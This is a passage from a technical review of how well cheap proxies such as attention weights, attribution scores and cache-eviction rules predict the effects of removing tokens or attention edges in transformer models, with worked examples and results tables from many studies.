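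Attention patterns led to heads that matter here, but this is limited support for using attention weights as a proxy. The search was for heads whose attention differed between two versions of a question, not for the edges with the largest weights. Floro and Benedetto acknowledge that it was also circular, because it used the same distinction that the knockouts later tested. At least three quarters of the binding strength survived the cuts in every model. Floro and Benedetto regard the measured drops as a lower bound, partly because later layers can compensate and partly because their search would miss heads that spread their attention widely but still write a strong signal.

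### Attention attribution

Before edge knockouts became common, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, proposed a way to score all the edges in a layer without cutting each one. They applied Integrated Gradients to the attention weights:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_{ij} = a_{ij} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial a_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

Here $A$ contains all the attention weights of the layer, and $F$ is the model's output as a function of those weights. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the weights grow together from zero to their actual values. In practice, the method averages the gradients at 20 points along the way. An edge gets a high score if its weight is large and the output is sensitive to it.

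Hao and colleagues showed that attribution scores can differ from attention weights in a version of BERT that judges whether two sentences contradict each other. In one example, edges involving the separator between the sentences had large attention weights but low attribution scores. The edges that contributed most to the model's judgment connected "don't" in the first sentence with "I know" in the second.

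These scores don't directly estimate knockout effects. Integrated Gradients takes the difference between the output with normal attention and the output with none, and divides it among the edges. If the output is the product of two attention weights, each edge gets a score of half the output, although cutting either one would reduce the output to zero. Attention attribution also scales the weights down without making them sum to one, so it doesn't measure the effect of giving the lost attention to other tokens.

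The main test removed whole heads instead of single edges. Removing the two heads with the highest attribution scores from each layer severely reduced accuracy, while removing heads with high average attention reduced it less. In a separate comparison on sentence pairs, Hao and colleagues scored each head by its highest-scoring edge and kept only the top 10% of heads. The model reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 40% when they chose the heads by a simpler gradient score.

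They also took word patterns from high-scoring edges and inserted them into other texts. Adding one pattern to the first sentence of each pair reduced accuracy from 82.87% to 0.8% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. Edge scores can therefore be used to find words that sway the model. But inserting words into a new text is a different intervention from cutting the edge between them in the original text.

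### Why an edge is strong

Some newer methods explain where an attention logit comes from. The vector at each position is a sum of parts, and the logit is a dot product of linear functions of two such vectors. Leaving aside normalisation and the encoding of positions, it is therefore a sum over pairs of parts:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{a,b} \big(x_i^{(a)} W_Q\big) \cdot \big(x_j^{(b)} W_K\big)$$

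where $x_i^{(a)}$ is one part of the vector at the receiving position, $x_j^{(b)}$ is one part of the vector at the supplying position, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) analyses attention in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. The paper examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Several attention heads attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because of a feature on "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle.

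This decomposition explains why the edge is strong, but Kamath and colleagues needed an intervention to show that it matters. They removed the feature from the keys of "Sally" in roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. The model then stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts instead. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally".

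The decomposition doesn't fully explain the attention weight either, because the weight also depends on the logits of the competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position but have no automatic way to find the terms that kept attention away from other tokens.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this competition. Its method, ACC++, splits the output of each earlier component into signals that an attention head can read. It ranks the signals by their contribution to one attention weight and removes them in that order, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The method treats the removed signals as the explanation for that weight. Repeating this backwards through the model gives a graph of the signals behind an answer. On the name task described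 earlier, the graphs for Gemma-2 2B had an average of 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method.

The removal in ACC++ does test what causes the attention, but it measures only the effect on the attention weight. Franco and colleagues separately removed some of the signals and found that this often affected the model's performance on the name task as well. Some signals may still strongly affect where a head attends while hardly affecting the answer.

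Removing a signal can change attention and the model's answer in opposite directions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) removed incoming signals from head 6 in layer 9, one of the name movers in GPT-2 small. When it removed a signal only from this head's input, the head's attention score fell but the logit of the correct name rose, roughly in proportion. Removing the signal for the whole model lowered the correct name's logit, as expected.

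### Removing two tokens together

Joint removal tests whether two tokens have an effect together that they don't have separately. The interaction between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$I_{ij} = f(x) - f(x_{-i}) - f(x_{-j}) + f(x_{-ij})$$

where $x_{-ij}$ is the text without either token. This is the quantity $\Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j$ from earlier with its sign reversed. It requires the outputs for four versions of the text: the original, the two with one token missing and the one with both missing.

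In the head with three tokens, masking A changed the output by 0 and masking B changed it by -0.857. Masking both leaves only C, whose value is -5, so the output falls from 1 to -5, a change of -6. If the separate effects added up, the change would be -0.857. The interaction is the difference between these two changes, $-6 - 0 + 0.857 = -5.143$.

This interaction arises only because the softmax shifts attention from A and B to C when they are removed. Setting the value vectors to zero instead gives changes of -0.6 for A alone, -0.9 for B alone and -1.5 for both, so the interaction is zero. The interaction from removal also doesn't depend on the attention weight between A and B, because the only edges involved run from the reading position to A and to B.

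Interactions can be negative or positive. The table shows three cases in which two equally important tokens support an answer. The middle columns show how strongly the model supports that answer.

| Relation between the tokens | Both present | Either one removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | 1 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Synergistic | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

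Redundant tokens supply the same information, so each can look unimportant when tested alone. In the post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a classifier that recognises French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word hardly changes the result, but replacing all the words changes it.

Synergistic tokens work only in combination. For example, a city's name in a question and the same name in the document that answers it may be synergistic if the model finds the answer by matching them. Removing either one does as much damage as removing both, so their individual effects add up to twice the joint effect.

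The phrase "never fails to impress" is a more extreme case. Suppose a model rates the sentence +1 for sentiment, -1 if either "never" or "fails" is missing, and +1 if both are. Each word then has an ablation effect of 2, but removing both has no effect, so the interaction is 4.

Better single-token scores can't solve this problem. Suppose a method predicts the output by adding up a constant and the scores of the tokens that remain. For any two tokens with scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, and with $c$ for everything else, the predicted interaction is

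$$(c + s_i + s_j) - (c + s_j) - (c + s_i) + c = 0$$

The predicted interaction is zero whatever the scores are. If the true interaction is $I$, the errors in the four predicted outputs must account for the difference, so at least one error has magnitude $|I|/4$ or larger. For A and B, even the best possible scores would give an error of at least 1.29 in one of the four cases, although the original output is only 1. AT2 has the same limit because it adds up the scores of the remaining sources. It can still predict well if interactions are small compared with the separate effects.

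The size of an interaction depends on how the experimenter removes the tokens. If the output is the product of two independent quantities $x$ and $y$, replacing them with zero gives an interaction of $xy$, and averaging over random replacements gives $(x - \bar{x})(y - \bar{y})$, where the bars mark averages. If either quantity equals its average, the second interaction is zero, even when $xy$ is large. MacLeod and colleagues use random replacements, so they measure the joint effect of the two values relative to typical ones.

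They also suggest removing a whole group of components and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, which takes less computation. A difference proves that some of the components interact. If there is no difference, there may be no interactions, or positive and negative ones may have cancelled out.

### How well proxies rank edges and pairs

No published study appears to rank individual token pairs by pair energy, or by any other score that takes little compute, and report how well the ranking correlates with the effects of either kind of removal. The closest results concern larger units, such as heads and sentences.

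The highest correlations come from *WISH*, which studied six models that describe images. For each word a model generated, *WISH* scored every head by the estimated effect of cutting its edges to the image tokens that supported the word. It then made the cuts one head at a time and measured their exact effects. The median Spearman correlation between the estimated and exact effects ranged from 0.9994 to 0.9999 across the models. But the exact effect was measured at the end of the head's own layer, as the logit the word would get if the model stopped there. No later layer could compensate for the cut or amplify it, so the result mainly shows that a gradient accurately predicts the effect of a cut within one layer.

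The ranking of heads changes when their effects are measured on the final output. *WISH* used the top-ranked heads to draw maps of the image regions behind each word. Ranking the heads by exact effects in their own layer gave nearly the same maps as ranking them by the estimates. Ranking them by exact effects on the final log-probability, with the same edges cut, reduced the maps' overlap with the named objects by 7.8 percentage points. Nothing else about the maps changed, so the two rankings must have differed considerably. The maps can't show which ranking better predicts the answer.

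*WISH* also compared sets of heads by cutting all their edges to the image at once and measuring the final log-probability of the word. Its own selection, typically 57 to 71 heads out of more than a thousand, lowered the log-probability by 0.21 to 1.75, depending on the model and dataset. Random sets of the same size changed it by at most 0.04. Choosing the heads with the most attention to the image worked poorly, giving at most 37% of the effect of *WISH*'s selection, averaged over the models.

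For a single word, the exact cuts took only 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the estimates, because they required recomputing just one position up to the layer in question. When the researchers processed about a thousand words together, the exact cuts took more than ten times as long. If only the effect within one layer matters, there may be little reason to use a proxy for a single word.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied pairs of sentences in 20 solutions to mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used two methods to measure how one sentence affects a later one. In the first, they blocked all later attention to the earlier sentence, in every layer and head, and measured the change in the model's predictions for the words of the later sentence. In the second, they had the model continue 100 times from just before the earlier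 sentence. They then compared how often something like the later sentence appeared when the model wrote the earlier sentence with how often it appeared when the model wrote something different.

The two measures had a mean Spearman correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the second measure. The measures also capture different effects, since blocking attention leaves the text between the two sentences unchanged, whereas generating a new continuation lets the model write different text there. A proxy that perfectly predicted one measure would therefore correlate with the other at only 0.20 on average.

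Bogdan and colleagues also tested an attention score for single sentences instead of pairs. They selected 16 heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received from these heads had a weak but consistent correlation with the second measure of its effect on later sentences (0.22, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30).

Proxies have done better at finding known connections between heads. Chen and colleagues traced credit backwards from selected heads of GPT-2 small and ranked the earlier heads that fed them. They compared the rankings with three types of connection that earlier interventions had found in the name task. The expected heads appeared in at least 95% of the tracings, with a median rank of 3 or better. A score from one forward pass can therefore recover strong connections, but this comparison doesn't establish whether it ranks the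 other connections correctly.

There is even less evidence on joint removal. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) measured interactions between pairs of tokens by replacing them with padding tokens. A Shapley interaction averages the four-term difference above over many choices of which other tokens are also missing. The average interaction fell steadily as the two tokens got farther apart. Distance is therefore a crude proxy for interaction, but an average trend doesn't show how well distance ranks the pairs within one text.

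*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) ranked token pairs in eight Gemma 3 models by an interaction score and checked whether pairs that people had marked came near the top. One prompt is a question about whether a recipe is suitable for a vegan guest, with honey butter among the ingredients. Such a test can show that a score is plausible, but the model may have based its answer on other words.

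A direct test would remove both words of each pair together in all 576 prompts of Jin and colleagues. Twelve words form 66 pairs, so with one replacement per pair, the test would take about 38,000 forward passes, fewer than training AT2 for a single model takes.

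## Removing many tokens in order of score

Testing every pair in a long text takes too many forward passes, so researchers more often remove whole groups of tokens. They rank the tokens by a score, remove a growing share from the top of the ranking and plot the damage at each step. If the score ranks the important tokens first, this removal curve rises quickly. Removing tokens from the bottom instead gives a second curve, which should stay flat as long as possible.

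### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define a measure for each direction. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its prediction for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that a score ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction's probability when $r$ is removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only $r$ is kept, so a low value is good. If the model gives its prediction a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.3 without $r$ and 0.85 on $r$ alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05. DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens so that it doesn't depend on a single size for $r$. This takes five extra forward passes per measure,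 whereas removing tokens one at a time would take 774 for the average film review in their benchmark.

Removal curves and rank correlations measure different things. In the earlier example, where an answer depends on one word out of 12, ranking that word first and the others at random gives an average correlation of 0.23, but the removal curve jumps at the first step. If the word is ranked last and the others are in perfect order, the correlation rises to 0.54, but the curve stays almost flat until the last step.

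The curve also includes the joint effects of removing several tokens. Suppose a document gives a date twice, and the model can answer from either mention. Removing one mention changes nothing, removing both lowers the probability of the answer by 0.8, and removing another word lowers it by 0.1. Ranking tokens by their exact single-token effects puts the other word first, so removing the top two tokens lowers the probability by only 0.1. If a score ranks both mentions first, removing its top two tokens lowers the probability by 0.8, although the score agrees less well with the single-token effects.

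DeYoung and colleagues compared several scores on models that passed each text through BERT and then an LSTM with one attention layer. The table gives comprehensiveness for the five datasets they used these models on.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Claims to verify (FEVER) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
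| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention clearly beat a random order only on film reviews. LIME did best, but it runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results, so it takes a lot of compute for a proxy. The sufficiency results were more mixed. On film reviews, keeping only the most attended words lowered the probability by 0.097, compared with 0.330 for random words. On sentence pairs, attention did worse than random, with a drop of 0.583 compared with 0.487. In three of the five datasets, attention still agreed best with the passages people had marked as evidence, so it is a plausible explanation there but not a faithful one.

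### Contribution weights and attention in language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone used both measures to test contribution weights, which account for the length and direction of value vectors as well as attention. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on texts of at most 512 tokens each from GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and FineWeb-Edu. They measured the change in perplexity instead of the probability of one answer.

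For each head, they averaged a token's score over all the positions that can attend to it, so early tokens did not score higher just because more positions can attend to them. In each layer, they set the projected value vectors with the highest or lowest scores to zero. They worked upwards from the first layer, so each later layer received the altered output of the layers below. They compared the four scores described earlier, using the absolute value of each contribution weight so that a token that strongly opposes the output also counted as important.

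On GSM8K, contribution weights did best and raw attention did worst in every model, whether the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens were removed first. The ranking was the same on FineWeb-Edu, except that attention did unusually well in DeepSeek-7B when only a few high-scoring vectors were removed. Each added piece of geometric information improved the results, with direction giving the largest improvement.

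Dividing value-weighted attention by the length of the output gave a small gain, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone attribute to differences in how much each head influences the layer. The division can't change how tokens rank at any one position, so the gain presumably comes from the averaging, which then gives less weight to positions where the output is large.

They also removed low-scoring vectors from Llama-3.1-8B while it answered questions from standard tests, including MMLU (general knowledge), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and Winogrande (common sense). The model kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates when they ranked vectors by contribution weights than when they used the other scores. The advantage over attention was less stable when they ranked the vectors of all layers together instead of layer by layer, but it remained in most conditions.

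### Leaving out the sinks

Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded attention sinks from these comparisons by never removing tokens whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the start token's vector. They argue that sinks carry no meaning and that removing them would distort a test of semantic importance.

When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, removing the vectors with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. The damage grew more gradually when they removed vectors in order of contribution weight, because those weights rank sinks lower. They interpret the collapse as a failure of attention, which "erroneously" marks sinks as critical. By the definition of comprehensiveness, however, attention succeeded, because the vectors it ranked highest were the ones whose removal did the most damage. Their interpretation makes sense only if importance means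 supplying information about the text, which sinks do not do.

The opposite problem appeared in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks. Most of the scores rated some of these sinks as unimportant, so removing the lowest-scoring tokens first took them out early, and performance fell. Protecting the sinks therefore hides a case where attention succeeds and other scores fail. There is good evidence that contribution weights indicate which ordinary tokens matter, but predicting the damage from removing any token requires treating sinks separately.

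### TokenRank in vision transformers

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, propose a score that includes indirect attention within a single head. They treat the attention matrix $A$ as a random walk, in which the weight $a_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from token $i$ to token $j$. After many steps, the share of time that the walk spends at each token settles at a vector $\pi$ that satisfies

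$$\pi^\top A = \pi^\top$$

This vector is called TokenRank. It is based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, and likewise includes a small chance of jumping at random, in this case to any token, so that there is only one solution.

Suppose token A gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to B, B gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to itself, and C gives all its attention to A. A receives the most total attention, 1.6 compared with 1.4 for B. Without random jumps, the walk never returns to C because no token attends to it, so C's attention to A doesn't affect the final scores. TokenRank is then 1/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 0 for C.

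To test the score, Erel and colleagues masked a growing share of image tokens in several families of vision transformers and measured how well the models still classified 5,000 images. They ranked the tokens separately in each head and cut all attention to the masked ones. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, relative to the original accuracy. A lower value means accuracy fell faster.

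| Score | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Attention of the central patch | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Attention of the classification token | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total attention received | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Every attention score did far better than random. TokenRank beat the best alternative by 0.06 in DINOv2, but by only 0.01 in the other three families. Simpler attention scores therefore capture most of what TokenRank captures in this test.

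This test also excluded the tokens with the largest effects from masking. The classification token ranked first in almost every head, and masking it reduced accuracy so much that the scores could no longer be compared. So Erel and colleagues left it unmasked, along with DINOv2's registers, extra tokens that hold no part of the image. They masked tokens only in the first half of the layers. In a small DINOv2 model, masking in more layers made accuracy fall too steeply, and masking in fewer had little effect.

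TokenRank would need changes to work in a decoder-only language model, where the first token can attend only to itself. A random walk that reaches the first token never leaves, so without random jumps that token would receive the entire score regardless of the text.

### Deleting audio tokens

Random deletion is a weak control if the high-scoring tokens differ from the rest in some obvious way. Park, Li and Qiu (2026), in *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, used stricter controls for language models that take speech as input. An encoder turns each minute of speech into 750 to 1,500 tokens for the language model. Park and colleagues trained a linear predictor to estimate, from the encoder's output alone, how much attention each audio token would receive from the audio positions over all layers and heads. In the model Voxtral, its predictions correlated with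 the actual attention (Spearman 0.79).

They then deleted the tokens with the highest predicted attention from 100 recordings and had Voxtral transcribe what was left. For comparison, they deleted equally many tokens chosen in six other ways. One set matched the top tokens in acoustic energy (loudness), which is unrelated to attention logits, and another matched their positions in the recording. The table shows how much more the word error rate rose when they deleted the top tokens than when they deleted each comparison set.

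| Comparison set | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 35% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Lowest predicted attention | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Loudest | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Same loudness | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Same positions | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Hardest to predict from earlier tokens | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Removing the top tokens did more damage than removing any of the comparison sets at every rate, so neither loudness nor position explains the top tokens' importance. The difference of 0.01 in the last row was not statistically clear, but a removal curve can't distinguish scores once the model has failed completely. By then, both deletions had raised the error rate from 0.07 for the full recording to about 0.93.

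The margins over the matched sets are somewhat inflated at high removal rates. Park and colleagues drew these sets only from tokens outside the top group, so at 35% they had to use tokens that the predictor ranked lower than those available at lower rates. This matters much less at 10%, where the margin over the set with the same loudness was already 0.53.

The effect was similar but smaller in Phi-4, where this margin rose from 0.08 to 0.29 as the deletion rate grew. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which answered multiple-choice questions, the top tokens also mattered more than tokens of the same loudness. In both models, the top tokens differed less from the loudest tokens, and some of these differences were not statistically clear.

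Park and colleagues trained another predictor for Phi-4 to estimate the attention from the last positions of the prompt, instead of from all the audio positions. This reversed the result, and deleting the tokens it ranked highest did slightly less damage than deleting those it ranked lowest. Yet when they used each kind of actual attention to shorten recordings for the Qwen model, the accuracies were within 0.03 of each other. They conclude that the deletion test can reveal differences that such shortening misses. But the two tests used different models and tasks, and the deletion test used predicted attention. For the last positions, those predictions had a correlation of only 0.59 with the real values, so the reversal may be due to the predictor's errors rather than to the attention it was trained to estimate.

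### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Models don't normally see texts with half the words missing during training, so a model may fail because the input is strange rather than because it lacks the information in the missing words. This is the spoofing problem on a larger scale. Comparing removal by score with random removal helps only if both leave equally strange texts. For example, a score that ranks verbs highly could look faithful because a text without verbs is especially hard to process. Matched sets like those of Park and colleagues reduce the problem, but researchers can match only the properties they think of.

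*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a more drastic remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher removes the highest-scoring inputs from every example, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on incomplete examples, they no longer differ from its training data. If its accuracy falls further than after random removal, the score identifies useful information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), a critique of ROAR, lists eleven papers that used it to compare attribution methods.

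Under ROAR, a drop in accuracy is evidence that the removed tokens were informative, but accuracy can stay the same even when they were. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a good score may rank "great" first. If "great" is removed, a retrained model can use "liked" instead and be just as accurate. If several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

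Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, address this with recursive ROAR. They mask 10% of the tokens, retrain the model, recompute the scores with the new model and mask the next 10%. Once "great" is gone, a faithful score should rank "liked" highest, so the next round removes it. On synthetic data with four redundant useful features out of 16, recursive ROAR removed the features in the ideal order, while ordinary ROAR did not.

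They summarise each curve in one number. If $b(x)$ is the model's performance after random masking of a share $x$ of the tokens, and $p(x)$ is its performance after masking by score, the number is

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(x) - p(x)\big)\,dx}{\int_0^1 \big(b(x) - b(1)\big)\,dx}$$

A score gets 0% if it does no better than random, and 100% if removing tokens in its order immediately removes all useful information. The table gives results for a BiLSTM with attention and for RoBERTa, a transformer encoder, on some of the eight datasets.

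| Dataset | Attention, BiLSTM | Gradient, BiLSTM | Integrated Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66.5% | 57.4% | 11.4% | 57.9% | 26.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| Review sentences (SST) | 15.7% | 7.6% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 32.9% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 36.5% | 18.7% | -13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
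| Three-fact questions (bAbI-3) | 77.7% | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | -27.9% |

No score was best for every task and model. In the BiLSTM, attention did best on sentence pairs and Integrated Gradients did best on review sentences. On sentence pairs, Integrated Gradients did worse than random in the BiLSTM but best in RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, so a result for one combination doesn't justify using the score on another. They did not test attention in RoBERTa because a transformer has many heads and layers, and therefore no single attention score.

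Attention looks better here than in Jain and Wallace's experiments, although the BiLSTM models and datasets are the same. One likely reason is that the largest drops usually came within the first 10% or 20% of masked tokens, so the most useful words may get the highest attention scores even if the rest are ranked badly. Recomputing the scores after each round also means that useful words with low scores in one round can score higher in a later one.

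However, recursive ROAR evaluates an architecture and not a single trained model, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Like the retraining tests of Wiegreffe and Pinter, it therefore can't show what a particular model relied on. It is also impractical for large language models, which are expensive to train even once.

### Masks that reveal the label

Retraining creates another problem, which Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. In their tests, the gradient scores measure what supports the correct label, so the choice of masked words depends on that label. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and it scores high in those reviews but not in negative ones. Masking then removes "and" from the positive reviews and leaves it in the negative ones. A retrained model can learn that reviews that still contain "and" are negative, and its accuracy rises even though it has fewer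 words.

Something like this seems to have happened with RoBERTa on the three-fact questions, where performance rose slightly at 60% masking. Recursive ROAR can limit the leak. Now that "and" indicates a negative review, a faithful score should mark it for removal in the next round. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a score look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. The value of -27.9% for Integrated Gradients may therefore reflect a poor score, a leak or both.

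If the model isn't retrained after tokens are removed, it can't learn to exploit information leaked by the pattern of missing words, but it has to process a kind of input it was never trained on.

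## Evidence from cache eviction

Language models that process long texts often run with most of their tokens removed, because keeping them all takes too much memory. The systems that run these models use the same kinds of proxy scores to choose which tokens to drop, so their results are evidence of how well those scores work in practice.

### What eviction removes

A model generates text one token at a time. Each new token needs its own query, but the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the system stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the model has to read it at every step. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Phi-3-mini, a small model whose weights take up about 7 gigabytes but whose cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 48 gigabytes.

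Cache eviction permanently deletes some of these entries, usually once, after the model has read the prompt. An eviction rule scores each token and keeps the highest-scoring ones up to a fixed budget. A low score is therefore treated as a prediction that the token won't matter for the rest of the text.

Evicting a token from a head's cache masks it for every later query, so the removal formula for a single head applies. But eviction is milder than deleting the word from the prompt, because by then later positions have already attended to the token and may have copied its information. Most systems also evict tokens separately for each head or group of heads, so a token can be gone from one head's cache and remain in another's. The answer may therefore depend on the word even when evicting its token does no harm.

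### From past attention to output perturbation

The simplest rule, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, regardless of content. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, while SnapKV counts only attention from the last part of the prompt. Later rules also use the value vectors. CriticalKV fills part of its budget by attention alone and the rest by attention times the size of the projected value vector. AnDPro multiplies attention by the dot product of the value vector and the head's output. For a single query, this ranks tokens in the same order as contribution weights. The newest rules use output perturbation, which is how much the head's output changes when the token is masked.

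The three-token head from earlier shows how these scores differ. Its output is 1, and tokens A, B and C have values 1, 3 and -5.

| Score | A | B | C | First token evicted | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | C | +0.667 |
| Attention times value length | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | C | +0.667 |
| Attention times dot product with output | 0.6 | 0.9 | -0.5 | C | +0.667 |
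| Output perturbation | 0 | 0.857 | 0.667 | A | 0 |

Only output perturbation identifies the token whose removal doesn't change the head's output. But if the budget allows just one token, output perturbation keeps B, and the output rises to 3. Attention keeps A, and the output stays at 1 because the effects of removing B and C cancel. Scoring tokens one at a time can't account for this cancellation.

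### DropKV

Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best set of tokens to evict is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Their rule DropKV, from October 2026, therefore scores each token separately:

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_{t=1}^{w} \left(\frac{a_j^{(t)}}{1-a_j^{(t)}}\right)^2 \lVert o^{(t)} - v_j \rVert^2$$

The sum covers the last eight queries of the prompt, and each term is the squared output perturbation for one of them. (The vectors here are those before the output matrix.)

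The rule comes with a guarantee for a single query. If a system evicts $k$ tokens from a pool of candidates with little attention, the change in the head's output is at most

$$\frac{1}{c\,(1-\varepsilon)(1-k\varepsilon)}$$

times the smallest change possible. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest attention weight in the pool, and $c$ measures how closely the differences $o - v_j$ point in a common direction. The guarantee requires a positive $c$ and a $k\varepsilon$ below one. It doesn't cover the example above, where the differences for B and C have opposite signs.

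On prompts of 128,000 tokens, both conditions held for 73% to 89% of the combinations of layer, head and query, depending on the model. The median factor in those cases was 10 to 12, so the guarantee is loose. DropKV's actual choices were much better. On sets of 20 tokens, small enough for Zhang and colleagues to try every possible selection, its median error was at most 1.16 times the minimum in every setting tested. Attention alone did almost as well on randomly chosen tokens. On tokens that the two scores ranked most differently, with half of them evicted, attention's median error was 1.09 to 1.15 times the minimum, compared with 1.03 for DropKV.

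The table gives average accuracy on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, with 128,000 tokens and a budget of 5%.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 84.8 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| StreamingLLM | 17.0 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
| SnapKV | 79.6 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| CriticalKV | 78.7 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| AnDPro | 79.7 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| DropKV | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.4 |

DropKV did best in all three models, while CriticalKV barely differed from SnapKV. More than 90% of DropKV's gain over SnapKV came from two of the 11 tasks, both of which require finding a particular item in a long text. On LongBench, a collection of more realistic tasks such as summarising and answering questions about documents, the gain was only 1.1 to 1.6 points.

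Zhang and colleagues attribute DropKV's whole gain over SnapKV to the value vectors, but DropKV also sums squared attention weights across queries, while SnapKV sums the weights themselves. Suppose one token gets a weight of 0.08 from one of eight queries and zero from the rest, and another gets 0.02 from all eight. The second has the larger sum (0.16 against 0.08), but the first has the larger sum of squares (0.0064 against 0.0032). DropKV therefore favours tokens that get a large weight from one query, even if all the value vectors are equally far from the output. Testing squared attention alone would show how much of the gain comes from squaring.

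### Which heads get the memory

A rule can also give some heads a larger budget than others, as PeekKV, from Go and Park, does for groups of heads that share keys and values. PeekKV scores a head by the largest attention weight the head gives to any prompt token, excluding the sink and the most recent tokens. The reference ranking of heads uses the same quantity, summed over the whole generated text.

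Scores from the last prompt token had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with this reference, compared with 0.77 for scores from the first generated token. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the correlation for the first generated token was only 0.41, because answers began with an average of about five formatting tokens. At the first token with content, the correlation was 0.77 again. PeekKV therefore lets the model generate text until it produces a content token, then takes its scores for both heads and tokens from that position.

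Go and Park tested how much each kind of score gained from this by taking it from the prompt instead.

| Source of the scores | RULER, 10% budget | HumanEval, 40% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the first content token | 89.9 | 72.0 |
| Token scores from the prompt | 89.3 | 66.5 |
| Token and head scores from the prompt | 78.7 | 62.2 |

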